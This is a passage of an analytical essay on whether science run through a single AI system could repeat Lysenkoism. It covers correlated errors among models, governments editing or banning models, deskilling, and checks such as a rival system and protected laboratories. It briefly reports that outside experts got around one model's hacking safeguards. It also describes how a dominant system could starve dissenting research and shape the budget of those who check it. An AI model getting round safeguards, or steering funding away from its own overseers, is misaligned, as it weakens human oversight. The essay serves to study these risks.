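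The government also wanted answers quickly, and an AI system could come to favor quick answers too, for a different reason. One of Miao's analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, while a wheat trial takes a season. If a system allocated money by the number of results it produced, it would pay for many analyses of old data and very few trials.

### When reviewers share an error

After 1948, every Soviet institute had to agree with Lysenko, so a second institute's agreement added no evidence. Agreement among copies of one AI model could be just as useless, even if nobody ordered it, because the copies are likely to miss the same flaws.

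Suppose that two reviewers each miss a fraction *p* of the flaws in research papers. If their mistakes are independent, both miss *p*² of the flaws. If the mistakes have correlation *r*, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the reviewers always miss the same flaws, the fraction that both miss is

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term is the covariance of their mistakes, the extra overlap that comes from failing on the same cases. With *p* = 0.2, the formula gives

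- 4% at *r* = 0,
- 13.6% at *r* = 0.6,
- 20% at *r* = 1.

In the last case, adding more reviewers doesn't help, even if there are a hundred. Five independent reviewers would together miss only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of the flaws.

Errors are substantially correlated even between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. This percentage is not the *r* in the formula, because it counts only questions that both models got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Two models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Copies of a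 single model would probably be at least as similar.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation itself. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

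9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Nine models therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. In the earlier example with *p* = 0.2, a correlation of 0.39 means that about 10% of flaws get past both reviewers. One reviewer alone misses 20%, so the second still helps, but much less than an independent reviewer would.

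Having several models vote does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Similarly, some people in Soviet biology in 1948 knew the right answer, but the official procedure could not identify it.

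Singer and Garzino Demo recommend replacing the single system with a community of different models. They argue that a varied group of researchers explores more ideas and is less likely to settle on a wrong one early. Their example is the cause of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers accepted that excess acid caused ulcers. A few kept working on bacteria, and decisive evidence that bacteria were the cause appeared in 1984.

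Their argument is sound for researchers who make different mistakes, but buying models from several companies may not be enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined 15 models on claims known to be true or false. In one test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered as much as their differences, so a better reviewer from the same family can be more useful than a worse one from another.

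Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. Lysenko's doctrine could have passed such a check, because he had rejected the chromosome theory that contradicted it.

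A shared AI error could be worse than the Soviet one in one respect. Many Soviet biologists only pretended to agree with Lysenko, and genetics recovered partly because people like Luk'ianenko had preserved their skills. If an AI model had learned a false theory of heredity, its copies would all share the error rather than feign it, and the correct theory might survive only in old publications and among people who still did research without the model.

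### The range of topics

One AI system would also influence what scientists study. Soviet cosmologists avoided models of the whole universe for more than twenty years, even though no rule prohibited it. AI could narrow research even if scientists weren't afraid, by making some questions much easier to study than others.

There is already some evidence of this. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that scientists who use AI gain influence, while the range of topics in their fields shrinks. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that these scientists also publish more papers and lead research teams earlier. Each scientist therefore has good reason to use AI, even if the field would be better off with more variety. The review considers the net effect on scientific creativity uncertain,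 since AI may improve the search for ideas close to existing ones while discouraging more distant ones.

How much harm this does is unclear. The original study found no obvious relation between how broad a subfield was and how often other scientists cited its papers or how much those papers changed the direction of research. It concludes that variety does a field no harm and probably gives it more chances of a discovery. But it also did not find that narrower subfields did worse.

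Research run through one AI system can still use varied methods. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, 20 runs of Codex used as wide a range of methods as 20 human teams, and Claude Code tried almost three times as many statistical models as Codex. But the researchers had chosen the question and supplied the data. Copies of one system may analyse a given question in many ways and still all overlook a different question that none of them was trained to ask.

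### Copies that defend rival theories

A supporter of using one AI system could reply that it would handle disagreement better than people do. Vavilov's and Lysenko's careers depended on the outcome of their dispute. A single system could assign half its copies to defend genes and half to defend the inheritance of acquired characters. No copy would lose its post for being wrong, and the system could give the losing side the same resources the next day. Singer and Garzino Demo similarly argue that AI teams can disagree for as long as necessary without the personal friction that makes this hard for people.

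Miao's experiment partly supports the reply, because copies of one model did produce substantially different analyses when they had different beliefs. But the copies also made respectable cases for opposite conclusions from shuffled data, and reviewers passed most of them. Hearing both sides helps only if the judge can tell which is right, and in one AI system the judge would be another copy with the same gaps in its knowledge. Singer and Garzino Demo warn that if a model's training data left out a chemical interaction, telling a copy to act as a critic will not supply that knowledge. They therefore want the models to differ in their training data and in how they work.

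Researchers could test the reply by planting known flaws in several hundred research reports, such as a missing control plot or a mislabelled bag of seed. One copy would review each report normally, and another would have instructions to attack it. Suppose that each copy misses a fraction *p* of the flaws and both miss a fraction *m*. The formula for shared error then gives

*r* = (*m* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

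If each misses 20% and both miss 12%, *r* is 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5. The researchers could repeat the exercise with two different models and with two people. If opposing instructions lowered *r* between the copies to the level found between the two people, without making either copy less accurate, this would be good evidence for the reply.

Planted flaws are easier to find than a false theory that everyone accepts. Developers could test whether a model can detect such a theory by training it only on texts from before 1984 and having it allocate money for ulcer research. They would see whether it kept funding research on bacteria, and whether the copy judging the evidence changed its verdict when given the results that later convinced doctors. The test would not work on a model with ordinary training, because its training data would include the answer.

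One dispute would prove little, so the researchers would need dozens, including many in which the dissenters were wrong. A system that backed every bold minority would have funded the work on bacteria, but it would also have backed Lysenko in 1929.

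## Could an error made by one AI system be challenged and reversed?

Even a very good judge of research will sometimes back the wrong theory, so it matters whether others could correct the mistake. Soviet biologists saw Lysenko's mistakes early, but after 1948 they could do little about them because they had only one employer, risked punishment, had lost their textbooks and fly strains, and had little contact with colleagues abroad. Each of these conditions would take a different form if research ran through one AI system.

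### Who develops the models scientists use

At the end of 2026, a few companies lead AI development. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clearly ahead in the United States. Their best models are closed, meaning users send questions to the company's computers and never hold the weights. The company can change or withdraw a model for everyone at once, and so can a government with power over the company. Other developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

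These open-weight models are not far behind. On 3 December 2026 the strongest of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. For hacking ability, the British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

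The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the private tests are probably more accurate. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released.

A model ten months behind the leader would still be very useful for checking the leader's analysis of a wheat trial, but less useful for finding out why the leader had reached a false conclusion. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, where developers also publish the training data and code so that others can repeat the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied all the information about data that the standard definition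 of open source requires. Fully open models do exist, including one that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and code.

The United States is also building a national research platform, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes a "single, coordinated" discovery system that joins supercomputers, laboratories and data. The order gave the department 240 days to review robotic laboratories where AI could direct experiments, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. More than 15 agencies had joined by the summer of 2026, GovCIO Media reports.

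Genesis brings together equipment more than judgment. The Department of Energy presents it as a partnership with industry and universities, and in December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the robotic laboratories could matter a great deal, because an AI system with its own laboratory would not have to rely on other people to report results, as Lysenko relied on farm chairmen to report harvests. If the same system also proposed the theory and judged the result, outsiders would need access to a separate laboratory to check the result.

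### One supplier instead of one employer

The Soviet state employed the biologists and ran the journals. No AI developer does either, and scientists would presumably still work for many universities and companies. But a second employer helps a dissenter only if it makes its own decisions. If five hundred universities asked the same system whom to hire and which proposals to fund, a researcher it rated poorly would get the same answer from all of them. Chailakhyan survived in the 1930s because the people who could hire him did not all consult Lysenko.

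Science could drift into this arrangement without anyone ordering it. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* explains that a widely used technology becomes more attractive as people build data, tools and skills around it, so even an early lead gained by luck can grow. For example, chips designed for computer games happened to suit deep learning, the method behind current models, and another method might have become dominant without them.

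The OECD essay describes a study of about 100,000 papers on AI. The range of topics grew from the late 2000s, then stopped growing in the mid-2010s and began to shrink, even though funding was growing and researchers were publishing far more papers. Companies worked on a narrower range than universities. The data end in 2020 and cover only research on AI, so they cannot show that biology or medicine is narrowing.

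However, scientists have good reasons to keep using several systems. Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored only three points lower on one index. A laboratory with a fixed budget may prefer the cheaper model, and one with confidential data may want to run a model on its own machines. All of science would probably adopt a single system only if the gap in ability grew much larger or a government imposed the choice.

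### Mistakes and imposed doctrines

Suppose a model gives the false answer that wheat inherits the effects of chilling. If this is an honest mistake, the model's owner gains nothing from it and will probably correct it when someone produces the evidence. But evidence may not help if the owner ordered that answer. Stalin knew in May 1948 that Lysenko had made scientific mistakes but still backed him.

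A company can impose a doctrine on its model much faster than a minister could impose one on colleges. In 1948 Kaftanov needed a national order and more than a hundred dismissals to change what students heard. The quickest way to change a model is to edit a paragraph of its system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. Every copy of the model follows the edited prompt from the next conversation. Retraining takes longer, but it leaves no written instruction that anyone could find.

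People have already used both methods on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, its system prompt briefly included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Both times, xAI blamed employees who had acted without permission, and after the second it began publishing Grok's prompts. That July, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead.

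Users noticed the May 2025 change within hours because it was so clumsy. An instruction to be slightly more sceptical of one theory would be much harder to spot, especially if the model gave a plausible scientific reason for each rejection. Publishing prompts helps expose such instructions, but not changes made by retraining.

China regulates chatbots openly. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to test each model on at least 500 questions it should refuse, and to make sure it refuses 95% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of another set of questions, on subjects such as China's political system and history, so it has to give acceptable answers on those subjects.

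Open weights limit such control, even under the Chinese rules. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity took a downloaded copy of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and retrained it to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Nobody in China could prevent this. Perplexity knew what to look for because the censored topics were well known, but a false belief that nobody suspected would have been harder to remove.

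US President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The truth requirement, that models put scientific inquiry first and acknowledge uncertainty, is unobjectionable. But the order also lists ideas it considers ideological, including unconscious bias, which psychologists study by experiment. An agency assessing a model's neutrality could therefore end up judging a scientific question.

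The order applies to what the government buys, so a company can sell a different version to everyone else. The order and the Chinese rules show that governments already want to influence how models answer disputed questions, though neither prescribes a theory of heredity or any other theory in the natural sciences. If most research used one system, governments would have a single place to exert that influence.

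### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models for all customers that night (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

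The government's reason was security. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards to stop users from exploiting its skill at hacking. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that experts at Amazon had found a way around these safeguards, and that officials thought Anthropic had brushed off their concerns. A source close to the company denied this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details. It adds that the demonstration the company had seen uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

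The restrictions were short-lived. Fortune (2026) reports that in late June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and both were available again on 1 July.

This was very different from the Soviet ban on genetics. The department did not rule on any scientific theory, and a researcher who lost Fable 5 could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor the same evening. Anthropic publicly disputed the decision, and no one went to prison for it. A government that believes a model could help people attack hospitals or power stations also has a legitimate reason to act quickly, which Stalin did not have when he banned genetics.

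How officials made the decision is more worrying. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after a dispute over military uses, so some observers suspected a political motive. The government has since completed a framework for reviewing new models but has not published it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

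Officials then used the same influence more quietly. Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of approval, though it gives no example. But officials could use their power over a release date to obtain such changes, and if the process stayed secret, scientists might never learn why the model's answers had changed.

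If most research had run on one system, a similar order would have stopped much of the world's science in an evening. Foreign scientists would have lost access first, even though they would be the most likely critics of a false theory imposed in one country.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption protects online banking and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. In 2026 AI began to find weaknesses in it. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Other cryptographers could test the HAWK attack by running the code and checking whether it recovered the secret keys.

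The next findings stayed secret. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would be limited to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

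VandeHei (2026) gives the security reasons in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The companies thought they could plausibly break the main forms of encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it. VandeHei considered the government's approach sensible, but could not establish whether all the companies complied.

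In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet, that the public faced no immediate threat, and that they would not publish their methods. The companies did not mention a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

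If the agency made the request as reported, it did so because it believed the results. Lysenko's patrons, by contrast, suppressed genetics as false and made biologists teach something else. The US government publicly urged organisations to replace vulnerable encryption, in effect admitting that the weaknesses are real, and a bank can act on that warning without seeing the mathematics.

Secrecy still hinders scientific scrutiny. The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers can attack those standards in their own ways, but they cannot examine the unpublished method to see whether someone could extend it. If both companies had overlooked such an extension, the specialists most likely to notice would not have access to the method.

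Secrecy is also hard to maintain when there are several developers. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and a third might do so in a country where they would be published. If only one system existed, its owner could keep a result secret for much longer, and nobody outside would know there was anything to look for.

### How dissent could end without arrests

Soviet geneticists knew who was silencing them, but scientists who disagreed with one AI system might keep their freedom and their salaries and still be unable to do the work that would prove them right. They would need computing time, reviewers who understood their theory, and younger colleagues who wanted to join them. If the system's honest assessment was that the theory was false, it would have sensible reasons to fund other work.

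A small shortage of recruits is enough. Suppose that 100 scientists work on a theory the system considers wrong. Each year 10% of them retire or change subject, and newcomers replace only 4%, because the grants and the interesting jobs are elsewhere. After 20 years the number left is

100 × 0.94²⁰ ≈ 29.

Nobody has been dismissed. The remaining 29 researchers are also older and have fewer people to review their papers. The system could cite their small output as further evidence against the theory.

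The OECD essay describes the same problem among researchers who choose for themselves. Someone who improves the leading technique gets published and hired, while someone who develops a second-best alternative bears the whole risk of failure, even if everyone would benefit from having it. Singer and Garzino Demo discuss a related worry, that scientists will come to prefer the questions AI handles well and wrongly believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis.

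AI could also make dissent much easier. A scientist with a downloaded model can search the literature, write software and reanalyse old data, work that used to require an institute. A modern Konstantinov could go through the yield data in an afternoon and post the result online for anyone to read.

This advantage is probably the largest difference from 1948. It applies mainly to questions that existing data can answer, since a dissenter without a grant still could not run a large wheat trial. Readers might also ask the dominant system whether the dissenter's post was worth reading.

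### Skills, strains and old models

If research ran through one AI system, genetics textbooks would remain online, and any student could ask a model to explain Mendel's ratios. But people would risk falling out of practice at the tasks the system does for them.

Doctors provide some of the best evidence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun to use AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods may explain part of the drop.

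An experiment suggests that AI can also keep people from learning a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and let half of them use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a test afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. Among the AI users, those who asked for explanations did better than those who only had the assistant write the code.

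Neither study followed research scientists, and nobody has measured whether years of using AI weaken a biologist's ability to design a trial or doubt a result, but the studies make that worry reasonable. Soviet breeders such as Luk'ianenko secretly kept using their skills during the ban, whereas a generation that had left experimental design to one system would have nobody who had stayed in practice.

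Living materials are vulnerable too, because someone has to pay for them every year. A system that allocated money could end a seed bank or a set of mutant flies by rating it no longer worth its upkeep. If the system worked on the premise that genetics was false, closing Vavilov's seed collection would count as a saving.

Older AI models are also worth keeping, because if a system has adopted a false theory, its predecessor may still be able to explain the rival one. Storing weights costs very little compared with maintaining flies, and in November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. But that promise depends on one company, and scientists outside it could not use the weights without its permission.

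### Foreign science when everyone uses the same models

Soviet biology recovered partly because geneticists elsewhere had never stopped working. Scientists today are much less isolated than Soviet ones were, since they can read foreign papers within hours of publication and translate them instantly. An altered translation like that of Rédei's paper would deceive few people today, because anyone can find the original and have a different model translate it.

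Foreign science helps correct an error only if it is independent, though. If laboratories in Moscow, Boston and Nairobi all rely on one AI system, their results could all contain the same error, and a scientist who can freely read foreign research may still find nothing that contradicts it.

Rivalry between the United States and China currently makes it easier to challenge an error made by one AI system. Although the rivalry has led to export controls and secrecy, it has also produced two groups of developers that do not take orders from the same government. Neither group has a reason to train its models to protect the other country's doctrine. But the models are only partly independent, because models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes. They would become less independent if developers trained them on each other's answers.

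### Replacing a faulty model

Lysenko's supporters kept many of their posts and went on training students long after 1964. A model has no career to protect and no loyal students, and its owner can replace it in a day. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers within hours. If scientists found a serious error, the owner could go back to an older model that evening and train a corrected one over the following months.

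A theory of heredity affects what a model believes about breeding, disease and evolution, so correcting one false statement can leave its consequences in place. Cohen, Biran and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024), found that methods for editing single facts in a model often failed to change related facts consistently. They tested much weaker models than today's, and full retraining may now work better than their results suggest, but the corrected model would still need checking on every subject the false theory affects.

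Retraining has its own problem, because the new model would learn from a literature that the old one had shaped. Suppose that 10,000 papers supported each of two theories when the system took over, and that it then approved 90,000 more papers for the false theory and none for the true one. The true theory's share would fall from a half to

10,000 / 110,000 ≈ 9%.

A model trained on all these papers would probably repeat the mistake. Developers could leave out everything written since the error began, but they would have to know roughly when that was, and they would lose the good work from that period too.

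Records would help reverse an error. A company can store every judgment its system makes, along with the evidence it was given, and have a new model review them all. Soviet geneticists in 1964 had no comparable records, so they could not go back through sixteen years of rejected articles and dissertations to find the good ones.

Reviewing old judgments would recover papers that the system wrongly rejected, but not the results of experiments that never took place because the system denied them funding. A wheat trial that needed ten seasons would still take ten seasons after the correction.

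The hardest step in challenging an error is the first one, when someone has to conclude that the system is wrong. Lysenko's critics could point to failed harvests and to rival theories abroad. Users of one AI system might ask it to explain a failed harvest and receive a convincing but wrong explanation that blames unusual weather.

### If one system served the whole world

Foreign science, the physicists' laboratories and Khrushchev's fall all helped to restore Soviet genetics, though nobody had planned them for that purpose. If the whole world did its research through one AI system, there would be no foreign science, and there might be no independent institutes or change of leader either. People would have to create substitutes for these before anything went wrong.

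They could maintain a second system in place of foreign science, with different developers, different training data and its own laboratories. It would not have to be as good as the main one to be useful, as today's open-weight models suggest. But its developers would have to avoid training it on the main system's output, which would be difficult if that output filled most journals.

Protected laboratories could choose their own staff and subjects, as the Novosibirsk institute did. Singer and Garzino Demo cite research showing that groups keep rival ideas alive longer when they work in partly separate clusters. The OECD essay recommends funders who tolerate failure and public computing facilities that would make academics less dependent on companies. Some staff would also have to work without the main AI system, or they would lose the ability to check it.

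These laboratories could repeat a random sample of the claims the system had approved. If the system estimates its own error rate at 5% and the laboratories test 200 claims a year, about 10 should fail. If the estimate is right, the chance of more than 20 failures is only about one in a thousand, so that many would be strong evidence that something was wrong. The sample would have to be large enough in each field, because 200 claims spread over all of science might include only two about heredity. The laboratories should also carry out some of the proposals the system had rejected, chosen by lottery, since otherwise a wrongly rejected idea would never be tested.

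A substitute for the change of leader is harder to design. Someone would need the authority to suspend the system, and they could also use it to threaten suspension unless the system gave the answers they wanted. The June withdrawal showed how quickly such a power can be used, and with how little explanation. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but asked for a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants compulsory disclosure, court review, and a possible override by Congress. The rules for a world system could also set a threshold for suspension in advance, such as the 20 failures in the example, so that the decision would not depend on anyone's opinion of the theory involved.

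The second system and the protected laboratories would cost money even in years when nothing was wrong. If they took 5% of the world's research budget, then over sixteen years, the length of the Soviet ban on genetics, they would use four-fifths of one year's spending. The main system should have no say in their budget, because by its own estimates most of the money would go to checking results that were already correct.
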